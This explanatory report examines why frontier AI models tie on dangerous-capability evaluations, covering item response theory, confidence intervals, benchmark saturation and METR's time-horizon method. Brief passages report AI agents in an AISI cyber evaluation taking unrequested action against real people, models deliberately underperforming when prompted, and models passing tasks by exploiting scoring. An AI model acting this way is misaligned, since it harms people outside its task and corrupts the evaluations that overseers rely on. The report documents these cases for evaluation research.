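# When Frontier AI Models Tie on Third-Party Dangerous Capability Evaluations

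## What third-party evaluations measure and what a tied score can mean

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attack a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models. A third-party evaluator is an outside organization, such as a government institute, non-profit or company, that also runs them. The strongest models from competing developers increasingly get the same score on these tests, or scores too close to tell apart. The models may be equally capable, but features of the test can also produce a tie.

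The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the main areas of concern in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several forms of test in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a review of its first two years of testing. Some are sets of questions or short security puzzles that software grades. Others ask for a long written answer, such as a laboratory protocol. In agent tasks, the model acts step by step in a simulated environment, such as a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for testing multi-step attacks. It acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it take actions. One question or task is an item, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed.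 AISI has each model attempt each task ten times unless it states otherwise.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations set a lower bound on capability but never an upper one. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better scaffold or further training, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have drawn out everything a model can do. AISI likewise acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. So when two models tie, they share the same lower bound, but their true capabilities may exceed it by different amounts.

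### Who runs the tests and who uses the results

AISI, a government organisation founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its trends report. It argues that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that others lack. It keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. It wrote the trends report to illustrate the general direction of progress, and states that the report is not meant to compare particular models or developers. Many of the ties in AISI's published results therefore come from tests that were not designed to compare models.

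AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers give it access to models under voluntary agreements. When it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

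Outsiders can now see less of that work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped making its reports on AI systems public. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Later that month it did ask for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is the improvement in people's performance when they have a model's help. The guide covers method, but a reader who wants to know why two models tied needs the results for those models, item by item if possible.

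METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes with a stated probability. AISI has adopted the method for its cyber tests. The rest of the field is made up of companies that evaluate models as a business. CAISI's official tasks include making voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as with developers.

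Developers make most of the decisions that rest on these results. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in the survey's original version of August 2024 used capability thresholds, levels of ability in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattack that trigger commitments by the company. Developers also use evaluations in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these arguments often assume that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. If a new model ties with an older one that is already in public use, its developer may argue that releasing it adds no new danger, but that argument is only as good as the test's ability to tell the two models apart.

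Governments mostly advise developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Why two models can tie

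The simplest explanation for a tied score is that the models are equally capable. This is plausible because AISI has concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the current best, so it tends to compare models of similar strength. Even then, models with the same total can have different strengths. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes how a model that is strong in reasoning and weak in factual recall can have the same mean score as a model with the reverse profile. This difference matters in a test of dangerous capabilities because one of the two skills may be the one an attacker lacks.

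Items can also be too easy. Two models that solve nearly everything will tie near the ceiling, the highest score the test can give, however far apart they would be on harder work. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and can't be told apart statistically. Items that are too hard also produce ties, because both models fail nearly all of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at AISI, found many items of both kinds in the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. The study dropped 188 of 5,255 items before analysis, some because no model had answered them and others because every model had the same result.

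A test can combine items that every current model solves with items that none solves. If every model solves the same 40 of 60 items and none solves the other 20, they all score 67%. No item separates one model from another, even though the scores leave room for improvement. Stagnation means that the best models score well below the maximum and still cannot be told apart.

When a test has too few items or attempts, random variation hides the difference between models. This is the only cause on the list that an evaluator can fix just by running the same test for longer.

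Faulty items are harder to spot. If the answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer loses the mark, just like a model that can't solve the item. Five such items in a hundred lower the highest practical score to 95%, and two excellent models will tie there. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) examined items on which success rose only weakly with ability and found that many had wrong labels.

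On agent tasks, a tie can depend on the evaluator's budget. The evaluator ends a run after a certain number of steps or hours, or a certain amount of money, and two models that are both still making progress at that point may get the same partial score. The scaffold can have a similar effect. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cyber benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of one class of items. When another team ran the same model with a new scaffold, it succeeded on 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. If a poor scaffold had held two models to 5%, their tie would have reflected the scaffold rather than their capabilities.

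Evaluators also choose which tools a model can use. AISI gave its agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to mirror what an attacker would have. In August 2026 it reported that some of them had taken sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed its test design before resuming most of the work. Models tested before and after the pause may therefore have had different tools, which is worth checking before comparing their scores.

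Finally, models can tie because they refuse to answer. A refusal gets the same zero as an inability to answer, so two models with strong safeguards can tie at the bottom of a test that either might do well on without them. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which avoids much of this problem in those tests. Deliberate underperformance would have the same effect on a score. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when prompted, but it had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

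### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A total score treats all items alike, so it doesn't show which of them could have separated two strong models. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams, helps show this by placing test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties on one scale. Truong and Koyejo explain the aim with a thermometer. The height of the mercury is a measurement of temperature, rather than just a score, because people understand how mercury expands with heat. IRT is meant to supply the corresponding link between passing items and having an ability.

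The simplest version is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model. It gives the probability p that a test-taker solves an item as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

p depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When they are equal, p is one half. As ability rises further above difficulty, p approaches 1, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Analysts estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each item.

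Suppose two AI models have abilities of 3 and 4, and each attempts an item of difficulty 0 and an item of difficulty 3.5.

| Item difficulty | Pass rate, ability 3 | Pass rate, ability 4 | Gap | Information at ability 3 | Information at ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 3.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The gap in ability between the models is the same in both rows. On the easy item, the weaker model succeeds about 20 times for each failure and the stronger one about 55 times. On the harder item, the figures are 0.6 and 1.6. The stronger model's odds of success are about 2.7 times the weaker model's in each case, and the one-parameter model gives the same ratio for any item because each unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same amount. That constant ratio produces a difference in pass rates of 3 percentage points near the top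 of the scale and 24 in the middle.

The last two columns show item information, which is how much one item adds to the precision of an ability estimate at a given ability level. For the one-parameter model, it is p(1 − p). If an evaluator is already almost sure that a model will solve an item, seeing it succeed adds little information. Information peaks at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely, and falls towards zero as either becomes nearly certain. The item of difficulty 3.5 provides about five times as much information as the easy one for the weaker model, and about thirteen times as much for the stronger model.

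*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) explains in its primer on the theory that information adds up over items, and that the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. In the example, 100 items of difficulty 0 give a standard error of about 0.89 for the difference between the two models' estimated abilities. The true difference is 1, so chance could easily hide it. With 100 items of difficulty 3.5, the standard error falls to about 0.29, and the true difference is easier to detect because it is more than three times as large. An evaluator would need more than 900 of the easy items to get the same precision.

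The most informative items therefore change as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues show this with HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. They simulated a model whose ability rose steadily over 50 stages of training and calculated how informative each item was at every stage. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard by the end. A fixed test with few hard items loses its ability to distinguish the leading models as they improve.

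Real items differ in more than difficulty. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a number a that sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

With the difficulty still at 3.5 and the two abilities at 3 and 4, a discrimination of 2 widens the gap between the pass rates to 27% and 73%, while a discrimination of 0.5 narrows it to 44% and 56%. Information becomes a²p(1 − p), where a is the discrimination, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the most information an item can contribute. A test may therefore have items of exactly the right difficulty and still separate models poorly, if success depends largely on something other than the ability being measured. A wrong answer key can cause this.

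The second parameter, discrimination, also changes what a tied total means. In the one-parameter model, the number of items solved contains all the test's information about ability, so two AI models with the same total on the same items get the same estimate, whichever items they solved. Truong and Koyejo explain that when items differ in discrimination, the total leaves out some of that information, and some items should count more than others. Two AI models can then have the same total but different estimated abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption of equal discrimination on their eight benchmarks and rejected it on every one, finding that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Their data concern behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, so the spread may differ in tests of cyber or biological skill.

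The three-parameter model adds guessing. On a multiple-choice item with four options, even a test-taker with no knowledge will be right about a quarter of the time, so the curve levels off at a floor c instead of falling to zero:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Difficulty is now the point at which a test-taker would have an even chance of passing without guessing. With c at 0.25, the pass rate there is 62.5%. Guessing also makes an item less informative. Peh and colleagues, who study the testing of people working with AI assistants, show that the guessing floor multiplies an item's information by 1 − c/p, where p is the pass rate, so this item loses 40%. Tasks that require a working result, such as breaking into a simulated network, leave little room for guessing. In the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined, adding the guessing parameter improved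 the model on only one benchmark by a standard criterion for weighing fit against complexity, and on none by a stricter criterion.

IRT cannot produce a finite ability estimate from a perfect score alone. If a model solves every item, any higher ability would fit the results better, so the estimate is infinite. Analysts prevent this by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely, as Hofmann and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do. Two models with perfect scores on the same items then receive identical, finite estimates, whose value is determined by the analyst's assumption. CAISI nonetheless uses IRT to put models and tasks on a common scale, and researchers disagree about how well a theory developed for people suits AI models.

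### Confidence intervals, and the difference between "no difference found" and "shown equal"

A pass rate is an estimate from a sample. A model that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts might have a true rate of 70%, but it might also have a true rate of 50% and have done well by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. If the test were repeated many times, at least about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts. For 70 successes in 100 attempts, the range is 61% to 79%. At the same pass rate, four times as many attempts would halve the width of the range.

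The formula breaks down where ties are most common. For a score of 10 out of 10, it gives a range of zero width, which would mean the model never fails. Exact binomial intervals avoid this by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the result. A model with a true rate of 69% has about a 2.5% chance of ten successes in a row, so the interval for 10 out of 10 runs from 69% to 100%. The interval for 100 out of 100 runs from 96% to 100%, and the interval for 5 out of 10 runs from 19% to 81%.

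Ten attempts at one item also can't replace ten items, because they measure the pass rate on that item and not how the model would do on another task of the same kind. Tests of people have long had the same problem. Peh and colleagues report that in performance assessments a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get, and that a dependable score requires many tasks. If evaluators pool 60 attempts at six tasks as if they were 60 separate tasks, the resulting interval will usually be too narrow for any conclusion about the wider skill.

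If two models each make ten attempts and one succeeds every time, the other must fail at least five times before Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, finds a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 70% will fail four times or fewer in about 85% of sets of ten attempts, so the test will usually find no significant difference between it and a model that never fails.

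Such a result should be reported as "no difference found". It depends as much on the test as on the models, and a smaller test produces it more easily. "Shown equal" is a stronger claim. To support it, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference between the models fits inside it. Suppose each model succeeds in 5 attempts out of 10. The observed difference is zero, but by the textbook formula the interval extends about 44 points in either direction, and no sensible margin is that wide. Two models with identical pass rates of 50% would need about 770 attempts each to bring the interval within 5 points in either direction. With pass rates of 95%, they would need about 150 each. Either number is expensive when each attempt is an agent task that runs for hours.

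The lower figure near the ceiling is misleading for evaluators who want to show that two models are equal. If the models of ability 3 and 4 each made a thousand attempts at the item of difficulty 0, the interval for the difference in their pass rates would run from about 1.4 to 4.5 points. That is inside a 5-point margin, so by the agreed rule the evaluator would have shown the two models equal, even though one is a full unit more able. On the item of difficulty 3.5, their pass rates would differ by 24 points.

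## A study of saturation in 60 benchmarks

Many of the standard tests that developers use to report progress no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how common this is across 60 text benchmarks. None of them directly tests a dangerous capability, but the study defines saturation and stagnation precisely and quantifies how close the leading models' scores are.

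The team began with 190 benchmarks used in 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept those that appeared in at least five of these documents, used only text, and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. The team then added two more from a search of highly cited papers, and others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its number of items and who wrote them.

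The final list runs from school mathematics and reading comprehension to agent tasks such as SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to more than nine years. Because the selection favoured popular tests, the results apply to the tests developers like to report, not to AI tests in general.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically tied and score close to the ceiling. They infer the ceiling from the best scores that models have achieved rather than from human performance, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent and because a test can still distinguish between models that have all passed the human level.

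The study treats stagnation, a tie well short of the ceiling, as separate from saturation because stagnation can end. A saturated test leaves a better model no room to pull away. But five models may cluster at 40% because they share a weakness, because the scores are noisy or because the test is insensitive, and a new kind of model may later pull away from them. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, as an example in conference slides with the same title as the study.

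It is often hard to tell which state a benchmark is in, because nobody knows exactly where its ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software repair test. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models frequently failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, so scores were closer to the practical ceiling than they appeared.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026), a review of 52 reasoning benchmarks, uses a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80% accuracy. This rule ignores the gaps between models' scores. It would count a test as saturated if the leading models scored 85%, 75% and 65%, even though the test separates them well, but not if they all scored 79%.

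### How the index works

The saturation index compares the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance might produce. It uses the top five because most of the benchmarks had results for only about five to seven recent, highly capable models.

The calculation starts by shrinking the number of items, n, to an "effective" sample size:

n_eff = n^0.5

The standard error of the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best score, s₅, is then

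SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff)

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range, R, and R gives the index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when the index is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above 0.9.

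If the best model scores 96% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the effective sample size is 20 and the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points. Dividing the 4-point gap by the standard error gives an R of about 0.53. The resulting index is about 0.75, which counts as high saturation.

Apart from the square root in the opening step, the calculation is close to the textbook method for comparing two pass rates. If all 400 items are used as the sample size instead, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, R rises to about 2.4 and the index drops to about 0.003, which counts as very low saturation. R is then also above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same scores can therefore support either conclusion, depending on how the analyst sets the sample size.

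The practical reason for using the square root is that the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the raw counts, the largest would have had tiny standard errors and, almost automatically, an index near zero. Some discount also seems sensible because leaderboards mix results from different set-ups, which adds noise that the textbook formula leaves out. But neither reason explains why the discount should be a square root in particular.

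Even the full item count understates the evidence for a difference, because the formula treats the two scores as independent although both models answered the same items. In the example, the best model fails 16 items and the fifth-best fails 32. A leaderboard that shows only totals doesn't show how these failures overlap, but suppose the fifth-best model also fails all 16 items that the best model fails. The models then differ on 16 items, all solved by the best model. If the two were equally capable, the chance of the same model solving all 16 would be about 1 in 33,000.

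Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their settings. When they replaced the square root of the item count with the full count, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their category. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave the same correlation, and 48.3% of the benchmarks kept their category.

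The paper also says that most changes were between neighbouring categories. As a partial check, the last column of the table below shows the index recalculated from the figures in the paper's published examples, using the full item count.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, best to fifth (points) | R | Index | Index with full item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
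| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five move by more than one category: MATH-500 from very high to low, LiveCodeBench from high to very low, and TruthfulQA from moderate to very low. Every change is downwards because a larger sample size can only raise R. The 49 benchmarks that changed category in the study's own check also moved down, so any count of highly saturated benchmarks based on the square root is at the upper end of the range.

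The category names can also mislead. The authors treat models as statistically alike when R is below 1.96, or equivalently when the index is above about 0.02. The best and fifth-best models on Humanity's Last Exam meet that criterion, despite a gap of 11.4 points over 2,500 questions. Yet the benchmark falls in the low saturation category, and the authors describe it as retaining strong discriminative power. The index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by how close their top models' scores are than for judging whether a particular group of models has tied.

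The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The authors use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model counts as being at the ceiling whatever its score. LiveBench has the highest index in the table with a best score of about 79%, and the authors describe it as stagnating. The index doesn't detect a tie between the best two models if the fifth is far behind.

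### What the study found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The headline figure of nearly half saturated therefore uses the square root and includes some benchmarks that have stagnated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, discusses this result and cautions that bunching at the top doesn't prove a benchmark is invalid, but does weaken any inference from a small difference in scores to a real difference in capability. The survey also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

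Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years), but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and number of items had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of items is partly built in, because the index uses that number. If two tests produce identical scores, the longer one gets the lower index.

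The effect of age has at least two possible explanations. Akhtar and colleagues favour exposure, meaning that developers tune their models against familiar tests and that items, or close copies of them, end up in training data. The other explanation is that models have become more capable. In 2021, GPT-2 scored 6.9% on the newly released mathematics problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, while the top five models in the study all scored above 98% on MATH-500. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause. The cause matters because evaluators can limit exposure by keeping items secret, but they can't stop models from becoming able to solve them.

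The study also compared groups of benchmarks to see whether particular design choices delay saturation.

| Comparison | Number of benchmarks | Result | Were the groups of similar age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or private test data | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference | Yes |
| Closed answers (such as multiple choice) or open answers | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference | Yes |
| Items from a template or varied items | 14 and 46 | No significant difference | Yes |
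| English only or multilingual | 44 and 16 | English-only more saturated | No: 48.9 and 32.9 months on average |
| Known faults or none | 40 and 20 | Benchmarks with faults more saturated | No: 51.5 and 30.9 months on average |
| Expert or crowdsourced items | 24 and 18 | Crowdsourced more saturated | No: crowdsourced older |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data gives no protection against saturation. This is the most surprising of these results and also one of the weakest, because the study had few private benchmarks, four in one version and eight in another. With four, the result could not have reached significance at the usual 5% level even if none of them was saturated, since a random draw of four from the 60 would contain no saturated benchmark about 6% of the time. With eight, the result would have passed Fisher's exact test only if none was saturated. Akhtar and colleagues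 compared the full range of index values, which uses more of the data, but they had the same small number of private benchmarks. Their failure to find a difference therefore doesn't show that private and public benchmarks are equally saturated.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the leading models after years of use. Because the groups differ so much in age, the authors say only that expert design may help. The five fully synthetic benchmarks also had low saturation, but they were too new to show whether that would last.

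### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The statistical reasoning applies to any subject, but the figure of 29 in 60 is much less applicable to dangerous capability evaluations. The closest benchmark on the list is AIR-Bench 2024, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they could carry them out.

The result on private data may not transfer either. Every benchmark in the study had public documentation, so even when the test items were hidden, developers could see what kind of problem to prepare for. Government evaluators can be more secretive. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and NIST keeps test data hidden.

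*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a theoretical account of what secrecy can and can't do. It models an item's power to separate the leading models as

φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

where φ, like item information, peaks when difficulty matches capability. Exposure covers both leaked items and deliberate preparation for the test. Secrecy holds down exposure but has no effect on φ, so in this model a perfectly secret test saturates too, only for one reason instead of two.

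The index suits some dangerous capability tests better than others. The formula for its standard error is meant for scores that are averages over a fixed set of items, and Akhtar and colleagues say that other kinds of score need their own estimates of uncertainty. The index would work for a set of biology questions, but the number of steps a model completes in a cyber range is a different kind of score, because a model usually has to finish one step before trying the next. The index also ignores the size of a test when the leading models all get perfect scores. If all five score 100%, the gap and the standard error are both zero. Akhtar and colleagues add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the index is then 1 whether the test had ten items or ten thousand.

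Akhtar and colleagues say that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, saturation may simply mean that the models have mastered that skill. Two models that reliably complete the same dangerous task are equal in at least that respect, but their answers may still differ in quality. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a judge compare two models' answers to items that a set of reference models had all solved. These comparisons predicted performance on the unsaturated items better than a baseline method did. The advantage shrank under a stricter definition of a saturated item, so how much information is left depends partly on how researchers define saturation.

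### Fixed benchmark lists in governance

Saturation affects regulators who rely on benchmarks. Akhtar and Reuel point to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which covers how models are classified as posing systemic risk, and to Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. They argue that fixed lists of benchmarks may be especially vulnerable, because official processes often can't replace tests as fast as they become outdated. In their view, the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known flaws, which creates "false confidence that a capability question is resolved".

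This argument is inferred from the study's general findings, since the study did not follow any regulator's list over time. But developers' reporting shows how such a list could fail. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other frontier models had no reported scores on MMLU, a widely used knowledge exam, or on MATH-500. A regulator whose rule relied on those two benchmarks would have had no published scores for these models. The paper also cautions that developers may drop a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation.

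Akhtar and Reuel recommend that developers report uncertainty, how close together the top scores are, and results for separate skills. They also propose an index that monitors saturation continuously, though it would depend on the quality of the leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers decide at the start when to revise, expand or retire a test once the leading models become indistinguishable.

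## METR's time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR reports how well AI models do software work on their own as a length of time, called a time horizon. A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a percentage, but the measurement can still saturate because METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail. In early 2026, METR was running out of such tasks.

### From human times to a time horizon

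In January 2026 METR adopted Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks grouped by similarity into about 80 families. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the examples of training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists adversarial inputs, which takes about four hours.

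METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is. METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks that have no usable timing, for instance because too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put these tasks at 29% of the suite.

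Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six or eight times, within limits on time and on tokens, which long tasks tend to use up faster. Software marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR staff look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and they re-score those runs. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds on a task of length t:

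p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR takes the difficulties from human times instead of estimating them from the AI models' results, which lets it report ability in hours. It also gives each AI model its own slope, whereas IRT gives each item its own.

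### Why the upper bound loosens first

In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper figure reflected the model's real ability, but its suite at the time had too few long tasks to rule it out.

The new suite was partly a response to this problem. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, did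 not take the number literally and wrote that it had become very hard to tell capability levels apart in this range. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower bound | Upper bound ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
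| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

In each case the upper bound is further from the estimate than the lower bound. The lower bound depends mainly on tasks the model solves. Opus 4.6 could hardly have a 50% horizon of one hour, because it passes most of the suite's many tasks of about that length. The upper bound depends on failures at tasks longer than the horizon, and the suite has few of these. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. The upper bounds of 55 and 66 hours therefore come from extending the fitted curve into a range where METR had no tasks.

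The five longest tasks provide little evidence about which of two models has the longer time horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would solve a 20-hour task 42% of the time, and a model with a 50% horizon of 66 hours would solve it 67% of the time. Over five such tasks, the first model would solve about two and the second about three. More attempts at the same five tasks would help little. Shorter tasks don't solve the problem either, because similar results on them may fit a steep curve that crosses 50% early or a shallow one that crosses it late.

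According to The Decoder, METR described the Mythos Preview result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours. It also said that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but not well enough for precise comparisons or extrapolations. If two models both have results of "at least 16 hours", one may have a time horizon several times as long as the other's.

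The table's intervals are also weak evidence of a tie, even when one lies entirely inside another, as with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The interval for Mythos Preview is the inner one. METR calculates each interval separately, by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. Much of the width comes from uncertainty about which tasks the suite happens to contain. Both models faced the same suite, so the difference between them is less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest.

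### How much depends on the choice of curve

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its results depend on modelling choices. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. For the note, METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

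The main reason is that strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The standard curve gives such failures almost no chance, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. To show the effect, METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. If two models do equally well on long tasks, the one that fails more short tasks can therefore get the longer 50% horizon.

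The next table shows how several changes to the analysis affect the result for Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages in the note.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as passed | 9 h | over 2 h |
| All AI models share one slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
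| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |

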